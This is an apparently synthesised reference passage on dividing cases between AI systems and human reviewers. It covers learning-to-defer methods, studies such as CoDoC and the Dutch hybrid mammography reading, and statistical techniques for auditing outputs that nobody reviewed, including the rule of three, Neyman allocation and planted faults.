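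One argument against asking for specific consent is that screening programmes don't ask women to approve the number or experience of readers, which also affect how many cancers a programme misses. But a woman who receives a normal result probably assumes that someone looked at her mammogram. If nobody did, she may want to know, especially if she later notices a lump and has to decide how much to trust the normal result.

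Responsibility for a missed cancer is also unsettled. Manufacturers' instructions usually hold the clinician responsible for decisions made with the software, which makes little sense when no clinician was involved. Nash and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the manufacturer or the hospital should be liable and expect the courts to help settle it. Allegretto reports that AITIC's researchers called for more work on the legal and safety questions.

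The net false omission rate suggests which women might bring legal claims. At a threshold of 0.05 in the San Francisco data, rule-out would have left unread the mammograms of 30 women whose cancers a radiologist had recognised. Each could have argued that ordinary care would have found her cancer. If radiologists used the time saved to find cancers in other women, those women would not know that rule-out had helped them.

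Bernstein and colleagues suggest that regulators could set the threshold where the adjusted rate is zero, after a local study of how radiologists read the remaining cases. That would protect screened women as a group, but it would not help a woman whose cancer was missed because her mammogram went unread. A programme that adopted this standard would therefore still need a policy on telling and compensating her.

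## Learning to defer to human reviewers

Learning to defer means training a rule that estimates, for each case, whether a human would judge it better than the AI would, and decides which of them should judge it. The mammogram risk scores used in MASAI and AITIC do not make this comparison between the AI and a radiologist.

### The reject rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow studied classifiers that may decline to answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, explain that research in this tradition charges a constant cost, c, for every case the machine rejects. If a wrong answer costs 1, answering costs 1 − confidence on average, where confidence is the machine's chance of being right. The machine should therefore pass a case on when

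**1 − confidence > c**

With c at 0.1, it passes on every case where it is less than 90% sure.

This rule is easy to add to an existing system because it needs only the machine's confidence. Its flaw is that c is the same for every case, which amounts to assuming that the human reviewer is equally likely to get any rejected case wrong. If a scan is too blurred for either the machine or the radiologist to read, review takes up the radiologist's time without improving the decision. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel criticized the reject rule for this, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits them with introducing learning to defer, which accounts for the human's errors as well as the machine's.

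### Four cases and two reviews

Suppose a service has four cases and time to review two of them. A human reviewer decides those two alone, and the AI decides the other two. The figures are invented.

| Case | Chance the AI is wrong | Chance the reviewer is wrong | Cost of an error | Expected harm if the AI decides | Harm prevented by a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 45% | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
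| B | 20% | 5% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| C | 2% | 1% | 20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| D | 30% | 20% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The reject rule sends A and D, the two cases where the AI is least certain, to human reviewers. The next table compares this rule with other ways of choosing which cases to send.

| How the service chooses | Cases reviewed | Harm prevented (of 1.35) |
|---|---|---|
| Least certain AI | A and D | 0.10 |
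| Greatest expected harm if the AI decides | A and C | 0.20 |
| At random | Any two | 0.225 on average |
| Largest gap between the two error rates | B and D | 0.25 |
| Largest gap, multiplied by the cost of an error | B and C | 0.35 |

Here the reject rule does worse than chance, because it uses half of the reviews on a case that the reviewer finds just as hard as the AI does. The last method is the same as the value-per-minute rule from the start of this reference when every review takes the same time. A third review should go to D, but a fourth would be wasted on A.

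In practice nobody knows these error rates, and the difference between the reviewer's and the AI's is hardest to detect on cases like C, which are the most valuable to review in the example. A service would need roughly 70 similar cases with known answers to distinguish the reviewer's 5% from the AI's 20% on cases like B, and about 2,300 to distinguish 1% from 2% on cases like C.

### Training an AI to defer

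A learning-to-defer system has two parts. The classifier answers the cases that the AI keeps, and the rejector determines who decides each case. Training tries to minimise the errors of the whole team:

**team loss = average over all cases of (the AI's cost if the AI decides, or the human's cost if the human decides)**

If the human's cost is always c, this is the same problem as the reject rule. If every error costs 1, whoever makes it, the best rule is to defer whenever

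**chance that the human is right ≥ chance that the AI's best answer is right**

If asking the human also carries a penalty, the human's chance of being right must exceed the AI's by at least that penalty. The human may have information that the AI lacks, such as details withheld from it for privacy. The rejector doesn't have those details either, but it can learn from past decisions which kinds of cases the human tends to get right.

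A computer cannot easily minimise the team loss directly. Most small changes to a model alter no decisions, so the number of errors stays the same and gives no hint about which change to make next. Researchers instead minimise a surrogate, a smooth substitute designed to lead to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. A model that classifies X-rays as "disease" or "no disease" gets a third output, and the three outputs add up to 1. The loss for each training case is

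**−log(output for the correct answer) − log(output for "defer")**

where the second term counts only if the human got that case right. Every case thus pushes up the output for its correct answer, and cases that the human got right also push up "defer".

Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the highest output gives the best decision. Suppose that 70% of X-rays of a certain kind show disease and the human is right about 80% of them. After ideal training, the outputs are 0.39 for "disease", 0.17 for "no disease" and 0.44 for "defer" (0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, each divided by their sum, 1.8). The highest output is "defer", which is the best decision because the human is right 80% of the time and the AI would be right only 70% of the time.

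A simpler approach is to train the classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the human will be right, and compare their estimates. With unlimited data and flexible models, this confidence method produces the same rule. But a simple classifier cannot do well on every kind of case, so it should focus on those the human finds hard. In 200 simulated data sets with two groups of cases, one of which suited the human, training both parts together made the team 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the confidence method (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1).

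The gain was smaller in a more realistic test, which used photographs labelled by crowd workers. The jointly trained team was right 96.3% of the time and sent 48% of the photographs to a person, while the confidence method was right 95.1% of the time and sent 21%. A simulated typical worker was right 95.2% of the time, so the confidence method roughly matched human accuracy with about a fifth of the labour. Neither method was penalised for asking a person, so the test doesn't show which would make better use of a fixed amount of human review.

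Deferral can also increase unfairness. In one test, a classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets as hateful or offensive was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. For a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups, the gap was 3 points. When the confidence method divided the tweets between classifier and reviewer, the gap grew to 45 points, and Mozannar and Sontag's own method was not significantly better. An organisation therefore needs to measure the fairness of the classifier and reviewers together, even if its reviewers are fair.

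Later theoretical work also found that the early surrogates lack a property called realizable consistency, according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*. Minimising such a surrogate might not find a model that makes the team free of errors, even if one of the chosen type exists.

### Triage as an allocation of effort

A rule that only decides between the AI and a human leaves out how much human time a case should get. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, had already posed triage as a broader problem of allocating human effort. Given a fixed number of units of effort, a planner chooses which cases the AI handles alone and divides the units among the rest, so as to minimise

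**the AI's errors on its own cases + human errors on the others, given the effort spent on each**

A unit of review could be a minute of a doctor's time or one doctor's reading. A second reading helps a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others, so an even split is rarely best. In MASAI, each case got either one reader or two, which is a simple way to divide review unevenly.

Raghu and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to diagnose eye damage from diabetes. Several doctors had graded each image separately, and a group discussion had settled the correct grade. The researchers trained one model to predict when the AI would be wrong and another to predict when doctors would disagree, as a stand-in for human error. They gave the AI the images where its predicted advantage over the doctors was greatest and divided the doctors' readings among the rest.

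Doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of the images and the AI on 4%. The best way of dividing the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%, although an individual doctor was less likely than the AI to err on only about 5% of the images. Part of the gain must have come from having several doctors grade each image not given to the AI, using the readings saved on the AI's images. The 3.5% is the best result of all the splits the researchers tried, so the true error rate is probably a little higher.

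Ranking images by the AI's uncertainty alone also improved on both the doctors and the AI, but by less. It picked out a group of images, 35% of the total, on which the AI made no errors, compared with 44% when the ranking also used predicted human error. The gains were much larger when the researchers ranked images by the true error rates, which no real service would know. Raghu and colleagues suggest that better predictions of who will err could now help more than further improvements in the AI's diagnoses.

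### CoDoC

Hospitals usually buy diagnostic AI as a finished product that they cannot retrain. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a deferral system designed for this situation. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC uses only the AI's score, and a hospital sets it up in five steps.

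1. The hospital collects past cases and records the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for each.
2. CoDoC estimates how the scores are distributed for each combination of clinical opinion and true diagnosis, and smooths the results.
3. From these distributions it calculates, for every possible score, how much more often clinicians are right than the AI. The hospital chooses how much weight to give missed disease and false alarms.
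4. CoDoC defers cases in the ranges of scores where clinicians have the advantage. The AI decides the rest.
5. A separate set of past cases determines how much smoothing to use.

The method in the German decision-referral study also deferred cases with scores in a middle range, but it searched directly for the best thresholds. When there are few past cases, many different thresholds fit them equally well, and smoothing helps to choose among them. The two methods gave almost identical results with large data sets, but CoDoC did better when it had fewer than 1,000 cases to learn from.

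The main test used old mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Sensitivity was lower than in most of the earlier studies, partly because the calculation included cancers that appeared up to three years after screening.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
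| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader only | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

When CoDoC deferred to double reading, it removed two-thirds of the readings and did slightly better on both measures. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false alarms, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%. The percentage of time saved would be smaller than the percentage of readings removed, because deferred cases take longer. If deferred cases took 67 seconds and the others 39, as untagged and tagged examinations did on average in PRAIM, removing two-thirds of the readings would save only about 54% of the time.

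The result for deferring to one reader is less convincing. The researchers describe this approach as more accurate than double reading, with 15% of a single reader's workload. But its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. The researchers counted a measure as "non-inferior" if it fell by less than five percentage points, which for sensitivity is about 21 cancers. A five-point fall in specificity would more than double the false alarms.

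A smaller American test shows that even a poor AI can be useful. On its own, the AI had a specificity of 70.0%, compared with 84.5% for radiologists, and missed more cancers. CoDoC kept the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity to 90.9% and halved the number of readings. Presumably the AI's lowest scores were reliable enough to clear healthy women whom radiologists would have recalled. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so the sensitivity estimate is very uncertain.

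CoDoC had mixed results with tuberculosis. In Dhaka, Bangladesh, 23,954 people had both a chest X-ray and Xpert, a laboratory test for the disease. The researchers simulated using the X-rays to decide who needed the laboratory test. They combined radiologists' readings with each of five commercial AI systems, all more accurate than the radiologists. CoDoC improved three of the five systems, which are shown in the table. The table's last column is calculated from the other two and is a minimum, because only people without tuberculosis can have a false alarm.

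| AI system | Gain in specificity | Human readings per 100 people | Readings per false alarm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer 1 | 2.7 points | 34 | At least 13 |
| Manufacturer 2 | 1.7 points | 27 | At least 16 |
| Manufacturer 3 | 5.0 points | 26 | At least 5 |

Each avoided false alarm saves one Xpert test, so deferral is worthwhile for Manufacturer 2 only if 16 X-ray readings cost less than one test.

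For the two most accurate systems, CoDoC gave no improvement over the AI alone. To test whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers allowed up to ten separate ranges of deferred scores and fitted them directly to the test cases. Even with this advantage, the rule gained almost nothing, so no rule based only on those systems' scores could have helped much. A rule that also used the image might still work, since radiologists could be better at some kinds of X-ray than at others with the same score. A hospital can run the same test of score-based rules on its own past cases before paying anyone to review deferred ones.

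All of these results come from old records, and Google funded the study. The clinicians made their decisions without knowing that an AI would choose which of those decisions counted.

### Hybrid reading based on certainty

A Dutch study led by Sarah Verboom returned to something close to the reject rule, with a better measure of confidence. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so a score near 0 or 100 is not always reliable. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that the AI produced two numbers for each mammogram, the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. If the uncertainty was low, the AI cleared or recalled the woman without a radiologist. If not, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

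The researchers used 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht, choosing the thresholds on half of them and testing on the other half. The AI's predictions were classed as certain for 38% of examinations, so radiologists' workload fell by 38%. Per 1,000 examinations, the hybrid strategy found 6.6 cancers and led to 23.6 recalls, compared with 6.7 cancers and 23.9 recalls for double reading. Only one cancer that screening had found would have been missed because of a certain but wrong AI prediction. It was a carcinoma in situ that the first radiologist had also missed.

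The AI was clearly more accurate when it was certain. Its area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy case, was 0.96 for certain examinations and 0.87 for uncertain ones. But deferring the uncertain ones helps only if radiologists read them better than the AI does, and it is unclear from the published figures how well radiologists did on them. The detection rates imply that double reading found only about 64% of cancers where the AI was uncertain, compared with 89% where it was certain, but the study's total counts of screen-detected and interval cancers imply little difference.

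The strategy also gives some women more human review than others. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score, and therefore to have two radiologists read their mammograms. The AI alone would have made 19% of the recalls. Verboom told RSNA that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggested that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls. This would add very little work, since only about 24 women per 1,000 are recalled.

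### A price on each review

Most of these methods defer a case whenever the human is likely to do better, even if only slightly. A service with a fixed budget has to be more selective. It can do this by putting a price on each review:

**defer if (expected harm if the AI decides − expected harm if the reviewer decides) > price**

The threshold for deferral should be set so that the deferred cases just use up the available reviews. In the four-case example, any threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 selects B and C. If the service loses one of its two reviews, the threshold must rise above 0.15, and only C qualifies. The value of adding staff for one more review is the harm that review would prevent in the best unreviewed case. With two reviews already available, a third would prevent 0.10 of harm.

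When reviewers differ in skill, the assignment rule needs a separate penalty for using each reviewer's time. Suppose a senior reviewer would be wrong on case P 5% of the time and on case Q 10% of the time, while a junior reviewer would be wrong on them 10% and 30% of the time. Each has time for one case. If the service assigns P first, P goes to the senior reviewer and Q to the junior one, and the expected number of errors is 0.35. Swapping the cases reduces this to 0.20. A penalty of 10 percentage points on the senior reviewer's time produces the better assignment, because the senior reviewer's advantage exceeds 10 points only on Q.

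*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system for assigning fraud-detection cases to human analysts. One model estimates the chance of fraud, and another estimates each analyst's chance of being right. An optimisation program then assigns a batch of cases together, within each analyst's limit for that batch. Training requires only one analyst's decision per case, which suits organisations where two analysts rarely review the same case.

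The researchers, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested DeCCaF on alerts from a million artificial bank-account applications modelled on real ones, with nine simulated analysts reviewing the alerts. Across six scenarios with different alert rates and error costs, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, apparently compared with an earlier learning-to-defer method. Based on the published costs, the reduction was about 13% compared with assigning alerts at random. But in one scenario, DeCCaF was not clearly better than random assignment.

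The test provides little evidence about which alerts to leave unreviewed, because people still reviewed 90% of them. Alves and colleagues gave each analyst and the AI about a tenth of the alerts to measure how well the system matched alerts to people. The analysts were simulated, with errors that followed a formula, and real analysts may be less predictable.

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, build the workload limit into training by setting a minimum and maximum share of cases for the AI and each expert. An expert above the maximum becomes less likely to receive a case, and one below the minimum becomes more likely to. They had first tried to reach a target share by adjusting a penalty by hand, but when they wanted the AI to decide 20% of cases, one setting gave it none and another gave it all.

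Nguyen and colleagues also found that sharing work equally can lower accuracy. In a test with three pathologists who were right 91%, 87% and 99% of the time, the unrestricted system sent 46% of cases to the best one, and the team was 97.4% accurate. Sharing the work equally lowered accuracy to 96.4%. Nguyen and colleagues consider such losses small, but the error rate rose by about 40%. In another data set, with eight experts of similar skill, sharing the work equally made the team more accurate. The unrestricted system had favoured experts who did well on the training cases but not on new ones.

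Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, train a system so that the AI decides at least a chosen share of cases alone. For the rest, the system either defers to a particular expert or combines that expert's answer with the AI's. They object to the common practice of setting the threshold after training by ranking all the test cases, because a real service often has to decide each case as it arrives. The practice also makes comparisons unreliable, because the same method gives different results depending on the share it was trained for.

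The objection is weaker for services that work in batches, such as a breast-screening centre with a day's mammograms to read. A limit fixed in training also doesn't adjust when staff are on holiday or ill, so Alves and colleagues apply their limits only when they assign cases. They also avoid training the classifier and the rejector together. A jointly trained AI may be weak on the cases it would normally pass on, and it would have to decide those cases itself if too few people were at work.

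### Does human accuracy stay fixed?

All of these methods estimate human accuracy from past decisions and assume it will stay the same once the system is in use. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Wind or heat often triggers the cameras, so about seven in ten images contain no animal. The researchers' deferral rule sent people only the 1% of images on which the AI was least reliable. They estimated that this would cut human work in a typical month from 302 hours to at most three.

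They then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred images. The message with each image could mention that the AI had deferred, give the AI's prediction, do both or do neither. The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the published averages.

| Share of correct answers | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
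| Message that the AI had deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people expected a hard image and concentrated more, but they did not record how long people took. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy, because wrong predictions misled people more than right ones helped them. On images the AI got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

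The experiment also provides direct evidence of the flaw in the reject rule. When people could not see the AI's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images the AI had classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong. The same images tended to be hard for both people and the AI. The researchers had chosen images so that the AI was right on half of them, but it was right on 57.7% of all the deferred images. If the sample had matched that proportion, people would have been right on about 60%, so deferring to these participants would have raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. By contrast, people who had labelled the full collection were right about 96% of the time.

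The participants were not wildlife specialists, and the researchers do not expect the same pattern in every task. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew that the AI had deferred. A service could try telling reviewers this at almost no cost, as long as it hides the AI's prediction until the reviewer has decided.

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. Sorting by certainty may avoid the low prevalence effect, because it need not change how common faults are. In the Dutch study, 8.6 per 1,000 deferred examinations showed cancer, as did 9.8 per 1,000 of those the AI decided. But the AI had removed many of the most obvious cancers along with the clearly healthy women, so radiologists would have been left with mostly difficult cases. They had originally read those cases among many easy ones, so the study cannot show how well they would do without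 the easy ones.

Such a list might also tire reviewers more. Nguyen and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50, but they treat each expert's accuracy as constant and leave fatigue to future work. In the English mammogram studies, detection declined little within a session, but most of the mammograms were easy.

Small changes in human accuracy matter most where the reviewer's advantage is slight. In the four-case example, a reviewer whose error rate on B doubled from 5% to 10% would still prevent two-thirds as much harm as before. If the error rate on C doubled from 1% to 2%, the review would prevent no harm.

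Deferral can also distort how managers judge their staff. Alves and colleagues warn that a system may send the hardest cases to the best analysts, who would then appear to make more mistakes than their colleagues. They suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. This would allow a fair comparison and provide new data for retraining the system as people's accuracy changes.

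## Auditing the cases nobody reviewed

A service that reviews only suspicious cases cannot tell how many faults it misses. Suppose an AI system flags 1,000 of a service's 10,000 daily outputs, and reviewers find faults in 100 of those flagged. The service's records will show that the AI flagged every known fault, whether the other 9,000 outputs contain no faults or hundreds.

| Share of unread outputs with a fault | Faults nobody sees | Share of all faults that the AI flagged |
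|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 92% |
| 1% | 90 | 53% |
| 5% | 450 | 18% |

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the patients with positive results makes a test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. In the example, reviewers saw only outputs the AI had flagged, 900 of which were sound, so the reviewed outputs alone would give a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

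The bias is common even in published research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. Another review found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

A large American trial of prostate cancer prevention shows how much disease can go undetected. Doctors usually take a biopsy only if a physical examination or a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) suggests a problem. The National Cancer Institute explains that doctors in the trial followed this practice during its seven years. At the end, they also took biopsies from men who had never had a suspicious result. Of 2,950 men whose examinations were normal and whose PSA had never exceeded 4.0, the usual cut-off, 449 (15.2%) had cancer. Only 67 of these cancers were high-grade, and many of the others might never have caused harm. An audit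 therefore needs to record how serious each fault is as well as how many there are.

According to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, statistical corrections for verification bias fail when the data contain few false negatives. In one example, researchers had checked only 97 of 6,745 people with negative results. A better solution is to check a random sample of the negatives, although in medicine this means giving some healthy people an unnecessary procedure. Checking an AI output harms nobody, so the main drawback of an audit is the time it takes reviewers.

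### The rule of three

In a random audit, every unread output has the same chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate across all of them. A sample of outputs that users complained about, or that are quick to check, does not give a fair estimate.

If faults are rare, reviewers will often find none. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a simple rule for interpreting such a result. If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

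**3 ÷ n**

The rule follows from the chance that an audit finds no faults. If a share p of the outputs is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* credits the rule to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

Suppose a service audits 300 of a day's 10,000 unread outputs and finds no faults. The true fault rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 faulty outputs a day. Lowering that limit to 0.1%, or ten a day, would take 3,000 clean audits, which is 300 hours of work at six minutes each. The service described at the start of this reference has time for 500 checks a day and would need 60 days if it used a tenth of them for audits.

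Even a good system may not get through 3,000 audits without a fault. If the true error rate were 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, the chance of finding no faults would be 22%, and at 0.01% it would be 74%. An audit that finds a fault is still useful, but the upper limit on the error rate is higher. One fault in 300 audits is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.6%, and two faults with up to 2.1%.

The rule also holds only if the auditor notices every fault. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed 30% of cancers when cancers were rare. If auditors miss faults at the same rate, the true fault rate after 300 clean audits could be as high as 1.4%, not 1%. Hiding the AI's result from auditors and mixing audit cases with flagged ones should help them miss fewer faults.

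Services should avoid adding up the limits for separate categories. Suppose a service has ten categories with 10,000 unread outputs each, and audits 300 from each without finding a fault. Adding the ten limits would give a total limit of 1,000 faulty outputs. But the 3,000 audits together are a random sample of all 100,000 outputs, and because they found no faults, the limit for the whole service is only 100.

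### Catching faults and counting them

When error rates differ between groups, the best way to catch faults is very different from the best way to count them. Suppose the 9,000 unflagged outputs have an error rate of 0.1% and the 1,000 flagged ones a rate of 10%, for 109 faults in total. To catch as many as possible, a service should use all 500 of its checks on the flagged group, where a check is 100 times as likely to find a fault.

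To estimate the total, it should use Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. As *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) explains, this method gives more of the sample to groups whose outcomes vary more, which makes the overall estimate as precise as the budget allows. The size of the group matters too:

**share of the sample ∝ number of outputs in the group × standard deviation within the group**

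For a yes-or-no outcome such as "faulty", the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the error rate. This is about 0.0316 for the easy group and 0.30 for the hard one. Multiplying by group size gives 9,000 × 0.0316 ≈ 285 for the easy group and 1,000 × 0.30 = 300 for the hard group, so 49% of the sample should come from the easy group. Errors there are rare, but the group is so large that a small mistake in estimating its error rate changes the total a lot.

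The next table compares four ways of using the 500 checks, assuming that reviewers notice every fault. The last column gives the standard error, which measures how far the estimated total would typically be from the true total of 109.

| Easy checks | Hard checks | Faults caught | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 50 | No estimate for the easy group |
| 100 | 400 | 40 | 31 |
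| 243 (Neyman) | 257 | 26 | 24 |
| 450 (in proportion to size) | 50 | 5 | 43 |

Reviewers would catch 24 fewer faults a day using Neyman allocation than by checking only the hard group. Neyman allocation also measures the easy group less well than the standard error suggests. With 243 checks a day at an error rate of 0.1%, reviewers would find no faults in the easy group on nearly four days in five. On those days, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 110 faults in the easy group, which actually has nine.

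One day's audit is therefore too small to reveal much about the easy group, however the service divides its checks. It makes more sense to separate the checks meant to catch faults from those meant to measure how common faults are. The service could use 450 checks a day to catch faults and 50 for a random audit of everything left unread, then combine the audit results over several weeks. The audit should include any flagged outputs that reviewers had no time to read, because the flagged outputs they did read may have had higher risk scores and more faults.

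A service that checks some groups more often than others has to correct for this when it adds up the results. Under the Neyman split, each check in the easy group represents 37 outputs, and each check in the hard group represents about four. Finding 26 faults in the hard group would give an estimate of about 101 in total, and finding one in the easy group would add another 37. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes methods that apply the same correction case by case. They use the AI's predictions and its uncertainty to set each case's chance of a human check, and weight each result by one divided by that chance. The correction does not work for cases that have no chance of being checked.

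Neyman allocation also requires knowing how much outcomes vary within each group, as *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) notes. For faults, that means knowing the error rates the audit is meant to find. The easy group should get 75% of the sample if its error rate is 1%, but 23% if the rate is 0.01%. A service that assumed the rate was zero would never check the group, so it would not discover its mistake.

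*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple sample for human review, organised by the AI's scores. More elaborate methods should be added only if they improve the result enough to justify their full cost.

### Using the AI's predictions to measure its errors

Prediction-powered inference reduces the number of human checks needed to estimate an average. It uses the AI's predictions for every case and corrects them with a random sample that people have also judged:

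**estimate = the AI's average over all cases + the average of (human result − AI result) in the sample**

For example, suppose an AI grader marks 4% of 10,000 customer replies as faulty. Staff check a random sample of 500 and find faults in 6%, while the AI had marked 4.2% of that sample. The AI's figure was 1.8 percentage points too low in the sample, so adding 1.8 points to the original 4% gives a corrected estimate of 5.8% for all the replies.

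The correction removes the AI's average bias, so the estimate does not depend on the AI being accurate. But a more accurate AI makes the estimate more precise, because the remaining uncertainty comes from cases where the human and the AI disagree. If they disagreed on 3% of the replies in this example, the service would need about half as many checks as without the AI's predictions. A refined version, PPI++, gives the AI's predictions a weight between 0 and 1, which limits the effect of a poor predictor on the estimate.

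The method is much less useful for the unread pile. If the AI has classed every output there as sound, its predictions are all the same and can't help the service identify the faulty ones. Risk scores that vary within the pile might help a little, but otherwise the service has to count faults in a random sample.

Ye and colleagues combine prediction-powered inference with Neyman's rule to divide human checks among many tasks. A task could be a survey question or the error rate for one type of customer query. Their rule is

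**checks for a task ∝ √(importance × difficulty ÷ cost of a check)**

Here, difficulty means the variation in human answers that remains after the best use of the AI's predictions. Part of that variation comes from people's inconsistency, which no AI could predict.

The square root appears because each extra check on a task helps less than the one before. Suppose two equally important tasks have difficulties of 4 and 1, and each has had ten checks. The next check would reduce the squared error of the estimate by about 0.04 on the harder task (4 ÷ 10²) and 0.01 on the easier one. The harder task should therefore get the extra checks until it has had twice as many as the easier one, because another check is then equally useful on either task.

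The difficulties are unknown at the start, so the method estimates them as it spends the budget. It begins with three checks per task. After each further check, it updates its estimate of that task's difficulty and finds the task where another check should reduce the error most for its cost. It also adds a bonus to the estimated difficulty of tasks with few checks. Without this bonus, a hard task whose first three answers happened to agree would look easy and might get too few checks.

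The researchers first tested the method on 100 simulated tasks with 2,000 checks. Its expected error was 3.4% higher than that of an ideal split based on the tasks' true difficulties, while an equal split's was 36.4% higher. The method matched the equal split's accuracy with up to 22.7% fewer checks.

The gain was much smaller on real data from a survey of more than 2,000 people, in which an AI model predicted each person's answers to 68 questions. The method needed at most 4.5% fewer human answers than an equal split, and the equal split was more accurate when there were fewer than about 1,650 human answers in total. The method had little room to improve on the equal split, whose expected error was only about 10% above the ideal. For 21 of the 68 questions, the AI gave everyone the same answer, so its predictions did not help.

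The poor results with small budgets came mainly from yes-or-no questions. If nearly all the early answers to a question were the same, the method classified the question as easy and moved on before its estimate was accurate. Audits for rare faults are especially prone to this error, because the first few dozen checks of a low-risk pile will usually find no faults, whether the true rate is 0.1% or 1%. A service that uses such a method should set a minimum number of checks for every group.

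Adaptive allocation is more useful when tasks differ in several ways. When Ye and colleagues gave the survey questions invented weights and costs that varied along with their difficulty, the method's error was up to 40% lower than with an equal split. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) instead predicts the difficulties before any answers are collected, using earlier surveys that both people and an AI had answered. This presumably works only if the new questions resemble the old ones.

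### Planted faults

Auditors can't count the faults they overlook. A service can estimate how many they miss by planting known faults among the ordinary cases and recording how many the auditors catch.

For years, airports have tested security officers by inserting stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes this system, which regulators in many countries require. The system records each officer's hit rate, the share of inserted threats that the officer catches. At many airports, European rules require officers who fall below a minimum rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

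The hit rate shows how well officers search but not how many passengers carry weapons. Similarly, planted faults show how well a service's reviewers catch faults, but the service needs a random audit to estimate how many of its outputs are faulty. It can then use the reviewers' catch rate to correct the audit's count. If reviewers find six faults in 3,000 randomly audited outputs and catch 80% of planted ones, the best estimate is 7.5 faults, or 0.25% of outputs instead of 0.2%.

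Estimating one reviewer's hit rate reliably takes many planted faults. A reviewer who catches 44 of 50 has a hit rate of 88%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 94%. If a service planted one fault in every 50 cases, a reviewer would have to check 2,500 cases before the service had even that rough estimate.

The measure is misleading if planted faults are easier to recognise than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate a sample of 600 planted-threat images. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they found that 34% of such images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system placed the threat among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it placed the threat in a bag. The researchers worry that officers may start looking for signs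 of editing instead of weapons.

The average hit rate at that airport was 88%. The study did not report separate hit rates for realistic and unrealistic images, but for illustration, if officers had caught every unrealistic image, they would have caught only 82% of the realistic ones. A few obvious fakes can make reviewers look better than they are.

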